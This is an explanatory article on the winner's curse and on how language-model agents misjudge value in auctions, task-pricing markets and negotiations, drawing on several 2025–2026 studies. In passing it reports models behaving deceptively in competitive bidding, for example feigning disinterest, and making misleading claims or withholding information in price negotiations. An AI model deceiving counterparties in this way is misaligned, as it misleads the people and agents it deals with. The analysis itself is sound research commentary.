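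This calculation assumes that the breakdown used values from 20 to 29. The appendix that reports the profits doesn't repeat the range, and an earlier version of the paper used values from 20 to 79. The wider range is unlikely because the profits vary too little. With values from 20 to 79 and noise of up to 20, the value would still have a standard deviation of about 5.8 given the highest of four signals. If the bidder with that signal won, its profit would vary at least that much under any bidding rule, but the reported standard deviation is 3.9. In the narrower range, the value has a standard deviation of only 2.9, so 3.9 is plausible. A wide range with much less noise could also produce it.

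The narrow range also makes the percentages for common-value auctions hard to interpret. For first-price auctions, the appendix gives the equilibrium formula from Kagel and Levin's setting, which holds only for signals at least 20 away from both ends of the range. No signal meets that condition in a range nine wide. With four bidders and a signal of 24.5, the full formula gives a bid of about 42 for an item that can't be worth more than 29. For second-price auctions, the appendix seems to use the bidder's full signal as the benchmark, which is correct in Kagel and Levin's setting only with two bidders. With more bidders, one that ignored what winning implies would appear to make no error.

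It isn't clear how much these formulas affected the models' scores, because the paper elsewhere describes the common-value deviations as based on profits. GPT-4o's first-price score was also unstable. It was 60% in the main test, but 39% when the researchers made the model's answers less random and 43% when they made them more random. GPT-5-mini's 30.2% is therefore a sign that it had trouble with common values, but it doesn't show how much money the model would lose or why.

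The earlier version's second-price auctions, with two to six bidders, are a better test of the winner's curse because a signal is much more informative about the value when the range is wide. On average, the models bid neither above nor below their signals, and winners did worse in larger groups. In theory, if all bidders bid their full signals in such auctions, the winner makes about 6.7 on average with two bidders and loses about 8.6 with six, ignoring the ends of the range. The models therefore seem to have bid much as fully cursed bidders would.

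### Too little shading at high signals

*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* (2026) also tested language models in common-value auctions. ChatGPT and DeepSeek bid against computer-controlled stand-ins for human bidders, some of which followed the equilibrium strategy. Both models shaded their bids, but not enough when their signals were high, so they suffered from the winner's curse. When their signals were low, they adjusted little for the chance that they had underestimated the item's value.

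Both errors could come from taking signals too literally. Shrinking an estimate towards the average value lowers high estimates and raises low ones. A bidder that skips this step and subtracts the same amount from every signal may bid too much when its signal is high and too little when it is low. GPT-4o's failure to use the range of values is a more extreme case of the same problem.

In the study, equilibrium bidding was not always the best reply to the language models, particularly when they bid aggressively. The case for it was weaker still in larger auctions and when the item's value was more uncertain.

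Whether the equilibrium bid is still the best reply to language models that overbid depends on how they overbid. In the first-price auction with four bidders and signals within 20 of the true value, each bidder should bid x − 20, where x is its signal. If three language models subtract only 10, or any other fixed amount below 20, the fourth bidder's best reply is still x − 20. When they subtract 10, its average profit per auction falls from 2.00 to 0.47, but no other bid would earn more. If the models subtract less as their signals rise, as ChatGPT and DeepSeek may have done, the best reply is slightly below x − 20.

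A bidder that has learned its rivals are overbidding can therefore do little about it in this setting. It may do better to look for auctions with fewer such rivals.

### Feedback in the prompt

*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* reports that adding the results of past auctions to a language model's prompt made the winner's curse less severe. Shah and colleagues found no such improvement when GPT-4o bid in 15 rounds of private-value auctions. In first-price auctions, its deviation from equilibrium was 25.2% in both the first five rounds and the last five. In second-price auctions, it went from 12.8% to 14.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

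These results are consistent because the two kinds of auction give bidders different feedback. A bidder who overpays for a common-value item sees a loss and has an obvious reason to bid less. In a private-value auction, a bidder can be far from equilibrium without ever losing money. Suppose an item is worth $60 to a bidder, who wins a first-price auction by bidding $50 when $40 would have been the better bid. The bidder sees a $10 profit, and to learn from it has to work out how often a lower bid would have won.

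The prompt may also have discouraged learning. Shah and colleagues told the bidders to learn from earlier rounds, but also warned them that values would change and that they shouldn't assume patterns would repeat. The warning was meant to stop them from seeing patterns in random values, but a model could also have taken it as a reason to ignore its rivals' past bids.

Even where feedback helps, a model may have learned only to subtract more from its signal, as people seem to do. A researcher could test this by giving the model feedback in auctions with three rivals, then telling it that the next auction has ten. In a second-price auction with signals within 20 of the true value, the model should subtract 10 against three rivals and 16.4 against ten, and it should make this change before it sees another result.

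### Prompts that set out the possible outcomes

A developer can also change how the prompt presents the decision. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested this on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. Three copies of a model bid in a second-price auction, each with a private value from 0 to 49. The best bid is the full value, but all four models bid below it on average, GPT-4o by 3.3 and Gemma by 5.3.

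One of the added texts, called a payoff tree, showed what could happen for different rival bids. Suppose the item is worth 30 to a bidder. If the highest rival bid is 20, any bid above 20 wins and earns 10. If the highest rival bid is 35, only a bid above 35 wins, and it loses 5. Bidding 30 gives the best possible result in both cases. The payoff tree roughly halved the models' errors.

The models also did better in an auction where the price rose step by step and each bidder only had to decide whether to stay in. The average error fell to 0.5 for GPT-4o and 0.3 for Gemma. Zhu and colleagues didn't show bidders when their rivals left, so the improvement came from the simpler decision rather than from new information.

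These methods may not work as well with a common value. In the payoff tree, the item is worth 30 whatever the rivals bid. With a common value, a low rival bid is a sign that the item is worth less, so each branch needs its own estimate. Suppose four bidders in a second-price auction have signals within 20 of the true value, and one bidder's signal is 100. A prompt with a payoff tree that kept the value at 100 in every branch would lead the model to ignore what winning implies about the value and bid 100, when the correct bid is 90.

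A correct payoff tree would need to show the item's average value for each possible rival bid, so whoever wrote it would have done the hardest part of the calculation for the model. Good bids would then show that the model can use the tree, but not that it could have produced one.

Telling the model to think about its rivals may not be enough either. In the private-value experiments, prompts that asked models to form beliefs about their opponents made their choices worse overall. Bidders in a private-value second-price auction don't need such beliefs, so the extra reasoning could only distract them. The same prompt might help in a common-value auction, where bidders need to consider what their rivals know.

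Zhu and colleagues also compared the models' bids with the short plans the models wrote before bidding. The payoff tree improved the bids more than it improved how well the plans expressed the strategy. A prompt to consider the worst case changed the plans but had no detectable effect on the bids. Whether a model mentions the winner's curse in its plan may therefore be a poor guide to how well it bids.

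### Choosing the wrong bid after the right calculation

Language models can bid too much even when they face no uncertainty about an item's value. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* gave six open reasoning models with 4 to 14 billion parameters a private value and a short list of possible bids, each with its estimated chance of winning. The model had only to find the bid with the highest expected profit:

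chance of winning × (value − bid)

For example, suppose an item is worth $100 to the bidder.

| Bid | Chance of winning | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | 50% | $20.00 |
| $70 | 70% | $21.00 |
| $80 | 80% | $16.00 |
| $90 | 85% | $8.50 |

The best bid is $70. In similar problems, the models often wrote down the correct profit for the best bid and then chose a different bid. Their wrong answers tended towards the highest bid on the list. The experiment shuffled the bids, so their order doesn't explain this. Five of the six models rarely made arithmetic errors.

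The experiment used 216 problems based on eBay closing prices and 216 based on a simulated advertising market. When the researchers made the models answer after 768 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one), wrong answers on the eBay problems cost 7% to 17% of the profit an exact calculator would have earned. Many of these errors came from cutting the reasoning short. Five of the models, when allowed to use up to 4,096 tokens and stop when ready, recovered 91% to 100% of the calculator's advantage over a model that did no reasoning.

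The results also depended on how the researchers asked for the answer. The weakest model recovered only 42% of the calculator's advantage on the eBay problems when they requested the answer without first marking the end of the reasoning, and 84% when they marked the end first.

A model with the same tendency to bid high would lose money in a common-value auction even if it calculated the selection discount correctly. The loss would look like the winner's curse, but a better explanation of what winning implies wouldn't prevent it. A company that runs such an agent can compare each bid with the figures in the agent's reasoning. In the eBay test, the models recovered 42–85% of the calculator's advantage after 768 tokens, and replacing bids that didn't match the figures in the models' reasoning raised this to 84–100%.

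This check works only if the company can read the agent's reasoning and the agent's figures are correct. If the agent calculates every expected profit from an estimate that ignores what winning implies about the item's value, its bid will match its figures but still be too high.

### Newer models and mixed auctions

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 or 2025 and are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. No published study seems to have tested the newer models in an auction with a controlled common value, or to have had different language models bid against each other in one. A newer model could probably derive the selection discount if asked, but it is less certain to apply the discount when told only to maximise profit, especially if the prompt describes a purchase without calling it a common-value auction.

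In the closest test of recent models, they set prices for customers whose preferences are hidden. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models from four companies in repeated sealed-bid competitions. The models that won the most customers, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, were often not the ones that made the most profit, such as Claude Opus 4.6. Even the best model earned less than a third of what it could have earned with the best prices in hindsight.

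Winning many customers at a low profit could be a sign of the winner's curse, or the agent could simply be charging too little. Comparing agents' profits with what the best prices in hindsight would have earned can't distinguish between these explanations. It also overstates the agents' mistakes, because no agent could have known in advance what customers wanted or how rivals would behave. Ahmed and colleagues also found that agents that learned fastest at first were typically the slowest to revise their beliefs after demand changed. If the same happens in common-value auctions, an agent that has learned a good discount from feedback may be slow to change it when new rivals arrive.

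Experiments in which a model bids only against its own copies can hide the errors that matter most in an auction among different models. *Best LLM at Predicting Car Auctions*, an informal test by the blogger eventwaves, found that GPT-5.5 consistently overestimated sale prices, especially for cheaper cars, while Grok 4.3 consistently underestimated them. If each bid the same percentage of its estimate, GPT-5.5 would tend to win the cheap cars, and its overestimates would contribute to any loss. In an auction among copies of GPT-5.5, every bidder would share the error. One informal test can't establish how large these differences are.

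Models from different companies may also undervalue the same items. In *Do Language Models Deceive?* (2026), several leading models bid in art auctions. They recognised famous paintings from the images, but valued them very low when the description gave no record of past ownership. If the paintings are genuine, the winner gets a bargain even with no selection discount. But the low bids are sensible if the missing record means that a painting is probably a copy, and the bids alone don't show which is true.

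The same study classified the models' behaviour as deceptive in 44% of competitive interactions, for example when a bidder pretended not to be interested. So an agent that can talk to its rivals before bidding shouldn't treat their apparent lack of interest as reliable evidence that an item is worth little. Their bids are usually better evidence, because a bidder who bids low to mislead its rivals risks losing the item.

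## AI agents bidding to carry out tasks

AI agents can also compete to sell their work. For example, a company might describe a software bug to several agents, ask each for a price to fix it, and hire the one that names the lowest price. In such a reverse auction, an agent can underestimate the cost of the job, as a building contractor can, but it may also lose money by overestimating its chance of completing the job.

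*Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2012) studies how to allocate tasks when each agent privately knows its cost and its probability of failure, but AI agents often don't know how likely they are to fail.

### Misjudging the task and misjudging oneself

In *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing*, Chen, Xin and colleagues (2026) treat an agent's chance of success as depending on how well its ability matches the task's difficulty. The bidders all face the same difficulty but differ in ability, and an agent can misjudge either one.

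Suppose a bug is equally likely to be easy or hard, and two agents can each fix 90% of easy bugs and 30% of hard ones. Each agent independently judges which kind the bug is, with 75% accuracy. An agent that judges the bug easy has a 75% chance of fixing it. If the more optimistic agent wins and a coin toss settles ties, that chance falls to 71% once the agent has won, because its rival may have judged the bug hard. The agent therefore needs to lower its estimate to account for how the winner is selected, even though it knows its own ability exactly.

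Now suppose both agents know how hard the bug is but not how good they are. Each can fix 60% of such bugs, but is equally likely to believe it can fix 50% or 70%. The winner's belief averages 65%, so the buyer tends to get an overconfident agent. But a rival's high price reflects only the rival's view of itself. An agent that believes 70% overestimates itself by ten points whether it wins or loses, and it can correct the error using its own record, without considering its rivals.

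Winning is bad news for a well-calibrated agent only if its rivals may have read the task differently. An agent that overrates itself wins more often, but it needs better calibration rather than a discount that depends on the number of rivals.

If every agent misreads a task in the same way, the winner learns nothing about its error from having won. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models from different companies predict whether they would succeed at 100 difficult software tasks. Before starting work, all three made the same prediction on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. The models may have misread the same tasks, or each may have overestimated its own ability. Either way, an agent would have been wrong to find a rival's equally low price reassuring.

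### MarketBench

*MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) tested whether six models could price their own work. The 93 tasks came from real problems in open-source software, and automated tests checked whether each fix worked. Before attempting a task, each model stated its chance of success and how much computation it expected to use. The models succeeded on 75.3% to 80.6% of the tasks, but their average stated chance of success ranged from 61.4% to 92.9%.

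The researchers then calculated a bid from each forecast. An agent receives its price only if it succeeds and pays a $2 penalty if it fails. If p is its chance of success, it breaks even with a bid of

(cost + penalty × (1 − p)) / p

The table shows this bid for three models at their average stated chance of success, ignoring the cost of computation. All three actually succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks, which would justify a bid of about $0.48.

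| Model | Average stated chance | Break-even bid | Auctions won | Reported profit per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | $0.15 | 84.6% | $0.303 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | $0.61 | 28.2% | $0.080 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | $1.16 | 5.4% | $0.006 |

Each auction had only one bidder, which won if its bid was below a reserve price drawn at random between $0 and $1. The winner received the reserve price if its fix succeeded. A bidder that bids $0.15 wins about 85% of such auctions. GPT-5.2's average forecast implies a bid above $1, so the model won only when it was unusually confident.

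Confidence determined which model won, as it did among the forecasters in *Competing Models*. The auctions didn't test whether a model can draw conclusions from its rivals' bids, because the reserve price was random and contained no information about the task. A model that understood the selection discount would therefore have had no reason to apply it.

Gemini earned the most, partly because it had no competitors. When it won, the reserve price averaged about $0.58, far above its own bid. It could actually do four fifths of the tasks, while the underconfident models missed profitable work.

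The reported profits also seem to leave out some or all of the penalty. Gemini failed 19.4% of the tasks. If it won the auctions for those tasks as often as the others, its penalties would average $0.33 per task, while its income could not exceed about $0.40. Its profit would then be at most $0.07 per task, but the reported figure is $0.303. Gemini could have avoided most of the penalties by bidding high on the tasks it was going to fail, but its forecasts were less accurate than predicting its average success rate every time.

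If an agent with an 80.6% success rate paid the full penalty, it would make about $0.06 per auction by bidding $0.15, $0.11 by bidding $0.48 and nothing by bidding $1.16. Overconfidence would still earn more than extreme caution, but competition could change that. If two such agents both bid $0.15 and the winner were paid the other's bid, the winner would lose an average of $0.26 per task.

### Payment on success and penalties for failure

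If the buyer pays whether or not the agent succeeds, the agent's break-even price equals its cost, and the buyer bears the risk of failure. If the buyer pays only on success, the agent takes on some of this risk, and it takes on more if the buyer also charges a penalty for failure. The table shows the break-even bids when an attempt costs the agent $0.10.

| Stated chance of success | No penalty | $2 penalty |
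|---|---|---|
| 63.2% | $0.16 | $1.32 |
| 80.6% | $0.12 | $0.61 |
| 92.9% | $0.11 | $0.26 |

Without a penalty, an agent that states a 92.9% chance of success bids less than two cents below one that correctly states 80.6%. With the penalty, it bids about 35 cents below. If the first agent's true chance is also 80.6% and it is paid what it bid, it loses about 1 cent per task without the penalty and 28 cents with it.

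A penalty for failure deters agents that know they are likely to fail, but not agents that wrongly expect to succeed. It can also help overconfident agents win, because well-calibrated agents raise their prices more to cover the expected penalty. The penalty still gives the buyer some compensation for failures and gives the agent's owner a stronger reason to check its forecasts.

Some models become more cautious after losing money on failed tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine coding contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. There was a 50% chance that the model could do each task. The models' decisions to accept or decline were roughly rational given their stated chances of success, but they overestimated those chances. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost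 no profit. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose, although it had not become better at telling which tasks it could do.

Chen and colleagues propose a payment rule that makes honest forecasts the best strategy under certain conditions. Suppose success is worth $20 to the buyer. Each agent's score is $20 times its stated chance of success, minus its cost, and the highest score wins. The winner receives $20 if the buyer accepts the work, but pays the buyer the runner-up's score either way. An agent with a cost of $12 and a stated chance of 75% scores $3. If the runner-up scores $2 and the winner's forecast is right, the winner makes an average of $1. If its true chance were only 60%, it would lose an average of $2.

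Honest bidding is guaranteed to be the best strategy only if an agent can learn nothing about its own chance of success from a rival's score. In the example of the two agents judging a bug, learning that the rival judged it hard would lower an agent's chance from 75% to 60%. Chen and colleagues prove that an agent can gain at most the value of the work multiplied by the largest such change if it departs from an honest bid. For a $20 task, that would be $3. An agent that forecasts honestly but ignores what winning implies about its chance of success can therefore still bid too aggressively.

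### Correcting an agent's confidence

Fradkin and Krishnan also gave each model a short summary of its record on the other tasks, including its success rate and how over- or underconfident it had been. The models' average stated chance of success rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to their actual success rate of 79.0%, but average profit fell from $0.085 to $0.082 per task. In their blog post about the study, *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)*, they explain that the summary shifted wins from Gemini to the OpenAI models but didn't give the models enough information about individual tasks.

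An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and forecasts an 80% chance of success on every task is calibrated on average, but a buyer can't use its forecasts to decide which tasks to give it. The forecasts would need to be higher for tasks the agent can do than for tasks it can't.

An agent's record may also mislead it when the tasks change. GPT-5.2 was underconfident in MarketBench, so correcting for that record would mean raising its forecasts. But on the harder tasks used by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its finished work a 73% chance of being correct, but only 35% of it was. The two tests used different versions of the model and asked for estimates at different stages, but they suggest that a correction learned on easy work could make an agent's bids worse on hard work.

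Fradkin and Krishnan also had the six models compete directly for 50 tasks, using a score that combined price, stated chance of success and expected cost. The models solved 23 tasks, compared with 27 when a single model assigned the work. The researchers blame Gemini's aggressive bids for crowding out models better suited to the tasks. When the models were given their past records and told to start from them, they solved 28. But they had solved 29 in an earlier run without the records, so these differences could be due to chance.

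*Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) offers stronger evidence that calibration improves the choice of agent. In this system, models state their confidence for each step of a problem. The system corrects these confidence scores using results from other tasks, subtracts a charge for cost and gives the step to the model with the highest score. The models don't set prices or get paid. The table compares the percentage of correct answers with and without the correction.

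| Test | Single model | Auction with raw confidence | Auction with corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVision (visual mathematics) | 53.3 | 49.3 | 55.3 |
| SPIQA (questions about scientific papers) | 48.2 | 46.9 | 56.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) | 68.1 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |

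With raw confidence, the auction did worse than a single model on four of the five tests. The correction helped on all five, though one of them, AIME, has only 30 problems. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the correction helped less on SciCode because its training data came from competitive programming, not scientific code.

Zhou and colleagues describe this as preventing the winner's curse, but the correction mainly addresses models that misjudge themselves. It is fitted to all the training tasks, regardless of which model would have won them. In the bug example, it would leave the 75% forecast unchanged, although winners fix only 71% of the bugs. Comparing each model's corrected confidence with its success rate on just the steps it won would show whether a selection discount was still needed.

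An optional second correction learns from recent auction results, so it could include some of this discount. It raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 70.7% to the 71.9% in the table, but it relied on access to the correct answers. A real buyer would need another way to check the work, such as running software tests.

### Learning bids from results

An agent can also learn from past profits what a task is worth to it, without stating its confidence. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) created markets in which the highest bidder buys a partly finished task, improves it and sells it to the next agent. The agent that completes the task receives the final reward if the result is correct.

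Suppose an agent expects to resell a task for 60 cents after spending 5 cents on computation. The task is worth 55 cents to the agent. If it bids 80% of that and wins, it pays 44 cents and expects to make 11. In the more successful version of the method, a small neural network learns to estimate a task's value from the agent's results on tasks it won. The agent learns the bid percentage separately, lowering it after a win and raising it after a loss.

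The agent estimates value only from tasks it won, so the estimate should already include any bad news that winning brings. The percentage is a strategic markdown. The experiments didn't measure how much selection lowered the estimates, so the agents' profits don't show that they learned the right selection discount.

In one market, agents bought and searched documents from different publishers to answer questions. They succeeded 73.4% of the time, compared with 48.4% for a single agent using the same small model. A single agent using a larger model succeeded 78.8% of the time but cost about ten times as much per task. On questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs, the market and a single agent using the same model did about equally well, at 85.0% and 84.8%.

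A separate language model scored how useful each of these agents would be at each step, and the agents learned what tasks with a given score were worth. They therefore avoided much of the self-assessment that was difficult for the models in MarketBench.

The learning method also affected how often agents succeeded. Those trained with PPO succeeded only 40.0% of the time in the document market. Gemp and colleagues explain that PPO compared each profit with the agent's recent average. As competition reduced profits, even a profitable win could fall below that average, so the agents learned to bid too little. They bid low because of this training error, not because they had allowed for the winner's curse.

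Low bids could also stop a market from working. In a simulated chain of translation tasks with only one possible buyer at each step, buyers learned to bid almost nothing, so earlier agents could no longer cover their costs and the chain collapsed. Adding competing agents with slightly different costs restored it, although two of the four bidding methods needed four agents at each step to work reliably.

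## Negotiation: what an accepted offer reveals

A buyer can suffer the winner's curse even when it has no rivals, because a better-informed seller is most likely to accept an offer when the item is worth little.

### The company-purchase game

Suppose a buyer can make a single offer for a company. The company is worth V to its owner, where V is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The owner knows V and accepts any offer of at least that much. The buyer doesn't know V, but it would run the company better, so the company is worth 1.5V to the buyer. *The Origin of the Winner's Curse* (Charness and Levin, 2009) credits Samuelson and Bazerman (1985) with first describing this game. In a textbook version that *Bounded awareness* quotes, V depends on how an oil exploration project turns out.

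The purchase looks safe because the company is always worth more to the buyer than to the owner. But if the buyer offers 60, the owner accepts only if V is 60 or less. The companies that the buyer can get at that price are worth an average of 30 to their owners and 45 to the buyer, so it loses 15 on average when an owner accepts. For any offer p up to 100, the average profit on an accepted offer is

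E[1.5V | V ≤ p] − p = 0.75p − p = −0.25p

Every positive offer loses money on average, so the best offer is zero. Before hearing the owner's answer, the buyer values the company at 75. If the owner accepts an offer of 60, the buyer should lower that estimate by 30, to 45. This reduction is the selection discount.

The economist George Akerlof made the underlying argument in 1970 about the market for used cars. In the company-purchase game, suppose buyers start by offering 75, the average value of a company to them. Owners whose companies are worth more than 75 to them refuse, and the remaining companies are worth an average of 56 to buyers. If buyers cut their offers to 56, more owners withdraw, and the remaining companies are worth an average of 42 to buyers. Each cut drives out the best remaining companies, until nothing sells. Buyers and owners then miss out on an average gain of 25 per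 company, even though nobody has lied.

Trade can survive if the gain from it is large enough, which in this game means the company must be worth more than twice as much to the buyer as to the owner. Trade can also survive if even the worst company is worth something. If V runs from 20 to 120, any offer between 20 and 60 makes a profit on average, and the best offer is 40.

### What people offer

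Most people offer between 50 and 75 in the original game, according to Charness and Levin. Ball, Bazerman and Carroll (1991) asked subjects to write down their reasoning. A typical subject reasoned that the company was worth 50 on average to the owner and 75 to the buyer, so an offer of about 65 would leave both with a good profit. But those averages include the companies whose owners would refuse 65.

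Buyers learn from experience to avoid this mistake only slowly, if at all. A buyer that always offers 60 makes an average profit of 15 on a third of its purchases and loses an average of 30 on the rest, but a few lucky purchases can hide this pattern.

In Charness and Levin's version without a seller, subjects made an offer and then picked one of 100 face-down cards, which carried the values 0 to 99. If the offer was at least as high as the card's value, they paid the offer and received 1.5 times the value. Across six groups, average offers ranged from 29 to 39, excluding a few offers above 100. The share of zero offers ranged from 8% to 40% and was highest in a group that had received more detailed instructions and already played an easier version.

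These averages are close to what Eyster and Rabin's cursed equilibrium would predict if the card were treated as a player. A fully cursed buyer values every company at 75, whatever the owner's answer implies, so it makes the offer p that maximises (75 − p) × p/100, which is 37.5.

The easier version is evidence against this explanation. Half the cards were worth 0 and half 99, so the only sensible offers were 0 and 99. An offer of 99 was equally likely to gain 49.5 or lose 99. Even a fully cursed buyer would offer 0, because it would value every card at 74.25, which is less than 99. Yet many subjects offered too much. When Charness and Levin presented the same choices as lotteries, with the possible gains and losses already calculated, about 80% of people chose correctly.

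Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019), in *Failures in Contingent Reasoning*, asked how much of the difficulty comes from uncertainty. One group made offers for a single company that was equally likely to be worth, for example, 20 or 120. Another group named one price that applied separately to each of two companies, one worth 20 and one worth 120. The researchers doubled the payoffs for the single company, so in both tasks an offer of 20 earns 10 on average and an offer of 120 loses 30. A third group made offers for one company whose value they knew.

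| Task | Subjects who consistently made the best offer |
|---|---|
| One company of known value | 62.6% |
| Two companies of known value, one price for both | 41.5% |
| One company that could have either value | 19.7% |

To count as consistent in the last two tasks, a subject had to offer the lower value in five rounds where that was best and the higher value in five where it was best. In the second five, the values were close together, such as 48 and 54, so buying at the higher price always made a profit.

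About half of the drop from 62.6% to 19.7% occurred when subjects had to consider two values instead of one, and the other half when they didn't know which value was real. A taste for gambling doesn't explain the effect of uncertainty. In rounds where the higher offer was best whatever a subject's attitude to risk, 65% of subjects always made that offer when there were two companies, compared with 48% when there was one.

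The subjects' advice to future players suggests that certainty led more of them to think through the possible outcomes. Of those with two companies, 52.5% described what would happen at both prices for both values, compared with 26.6% of those with one company.

Ellis and Spiegler point out that a buyer facing one company also has to imagine the owner accepting and work out what that would imply about the company's value. A buyer facing two companies already knows both values, so it only needs to work out which companies it would get. Some of the apparent effect of uncertainty could therefore come from the difficulty of reasoning from an imagined acceptance. But Martínez-Marquina and colleagues also found that certainty helped in a guessing task with no offers, so uncertainty probably causes some difficulty of its own.

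As in auctions, mistaken beliefs about other people seem unlikely to be the main cause, since subjects still make the error when a card replaces the seller. Economists call this kind of error a failure of contingent thinking, which Niederle and Vespa (2023) review in *Cognitive Limitations*. Such failures don't explain every bad offer, because more than a third of subjects made mistakes even when they knew the company's value.

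### When an acceptance should lower the buyer's estimate

The owner in the company-purchase game knows a fact that the buyer doesn't. In other negotiations, the two sides may have the same facts but different models, or the seller may accept for reasons unrelated to the item's worth.

Suppose the buyer uses its model to estimate that the company is worth 50 to its owner, and therefore 75 to the buyer. The buyer offers 40 and the owner accepts. The table shows the buyer's new estimate under different beliefs about the owner.

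| What the buyer believes about the owner | Estimate after acceptance | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| The owner knows the true value | 30 | −10 |
| There is an even chance that the owner knows the true value or needs cash and would accept any offer of 40 or more | 62 | 22 |
| The owner has the same data as the buyer and a different model, which has a 25% chance of being the right one | 64 | 24 |
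| The owner has the same data as the buyer and a model that is certainly wrong | 75 | 35 |

In the third row, the buyer doesn't know the owner's estimate and thinks it could be anything from 0 to 100. If the owner accepts 40, the owner's estimate is 20 on average, which would make the company worth 30 to the buyer. The buyer weights this 30 at 25% and its own estimate of 75 at 75%.

An acceptance should therefore lower the buyer's estimate whenever the owner might know something the buyer doesn't, or might have the better model. The buyer can ignore the acceptance only if it is sure that the owner's decision doesn't depend on the item's worth, or that the owner's model adds nothing to its own. Few buyers can be sure of either, and a buyer of houses is especially unlikely to be when the owners live in them.

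The same reasoning applies to a seller that knows less than the buyer. If a buyer with a better model immediately accepts the asking price for an old painting, the seller should suspect that the painting is worth more.

In a longer negotiation, the buyer can also learn from refusals. Suppose the buyer in the company-purchase game raises its offer in steps of 10, and the owner takes the first offer that is at least V. If the owner refuses 70 and then accepts 80, V must be between 70 and 80, so the company is worth an average of 112.5 to the buyer. The buyer loses money on average when the owner accepts the first offer, but makes an average profit of 20 over the whole sequence. However, a refusal is evidence of a higher value only if the owner isn't just holding out for more. An owner who expected the offers to keep rising would wait for 100 whatever the company's value, and the buyer would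 then pay 100 for companies worth 75 on average.

### Losing contracts between language models

An AI agent can sign a losing contract without misjudging what an acceptance reveals. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports on 9,840 negotiations between language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a seller with a production cost of 30 per unit and a buyer that could resell each unit for 60 had to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand would average 40 or 80 units.

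In the main experiment, each of nine models negotiated with copies of itself, 2,160 times in all. They reached agreement 98.9% of the time, but one side could expect to lose money in 6.5% of the contracts. The rate depended strongly on the model:

| Group of models | Contracts with an expected loss for one side |
|---|---|
| Three strongest | 0.0% |
| Three mid-level | 0.6% |
| Three weakest | 19.2% |

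GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models without a reasoning stage, signed most of the losing contracts, even though the prompts had told every model to reject them.

These losses aren't examples of the winner's curse. Suppose the two sides agree on 60 units for 2,700. The seller makes 900 whether demand is high or low, so the buyer's acceptance gives it no reason to expect a lower profit. The buyer knows whether demand averages 80 units, in which case it expects to make about 900, or 40 units, in which case it expects to lose about 300. Each side can therefore tell from its own figures whether to expect a loss. In 79% of the losing contracts, the buyer agreed to pay more than its expected revenue, and in the rest, the seller agreed to less than its costs. A program that checked expected profit before signing could prevent these losses, but it wouldn't protect a buyer in the company-purchase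 game if the program valued every company at 75.

The seller did have a reason to infer the buyer's demand, because it could charge more if demand was high. Buyers with high demand sometimes pretended it was low, but a seller that believed them would still make a profit, though a smaller one.

An agent that accepted every offer would reach agreement every time, so the high agreement rate isn't evidence of good judgement either. In the company-purchase game, a buyer that closes more deals loses more money.

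The models also differed in how they divided the profit. When Qwen3-Max negotiated with itself, the buyer received 91% of the profit, but when GPT-5.2 negotiated with itself, the buyer received 38%. Since both sides used the same model, the gap reflects how each model plays buyer and seller, not one negotiator being stronger than the other. An agent that gives away profit may seem to have misjudged the item's value.

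### Trusting what the other side says

An agent that believes a seller's claims seems likely to overpay. *Used Car Salesbots* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested whether language models do. Each of five models negotiated with a copy of itself over ten cheap goods, such as a kilogram of rice. In each of six rounds, both sides sent a message and a price. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. Each model completed 80 negotiations in each of four conditions, which varied who knew the other side's price limit.

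Another language model scored honesty and credulity from 0 to 4, with 2 as neutral. When only one side knew both limits, that side scored between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty, which mostly meant misleading claims or withheld information. The other side scored between 2.3 and 2.7 for credulity, so it was slightly too trusting. The exact scores depended on which model judged them.

The less-informed side got the better deal. Buyers who didn't know the seller's limit received 58% to 70% of the gains, and sellers who didn't know the buyer's limit received 62% to 68%. In about two thirds of negotiations, the less-informed side opened with a price the other side could only have accepted at a loss. The informed side made less aggressive opening offers and conceded more than it did when both sides were fully informed.

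This advantage wouldn't carry over to the company-purchase game. The buyer's limit for rice was always above the seller's, and each side knew its own limit, so the buyer couldn't learn from an acceptance that the rice was worth less than it thought. The experiment tests bargaining and trust, but not what a buyer infers from an acceptance. A buyer that believed a false claim about an item's condition would misjudge the item itself.

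Training one side can leave the other worse off. After Qwen3-8B, a small model, was trained to maximise its profit as a seller, one version sold at an average price above the untrained buyer's limit. To avoid overpaying, the buyer again needed only to compare the price with that limit, which it already had.

### Reading a seller's incentives from its prices

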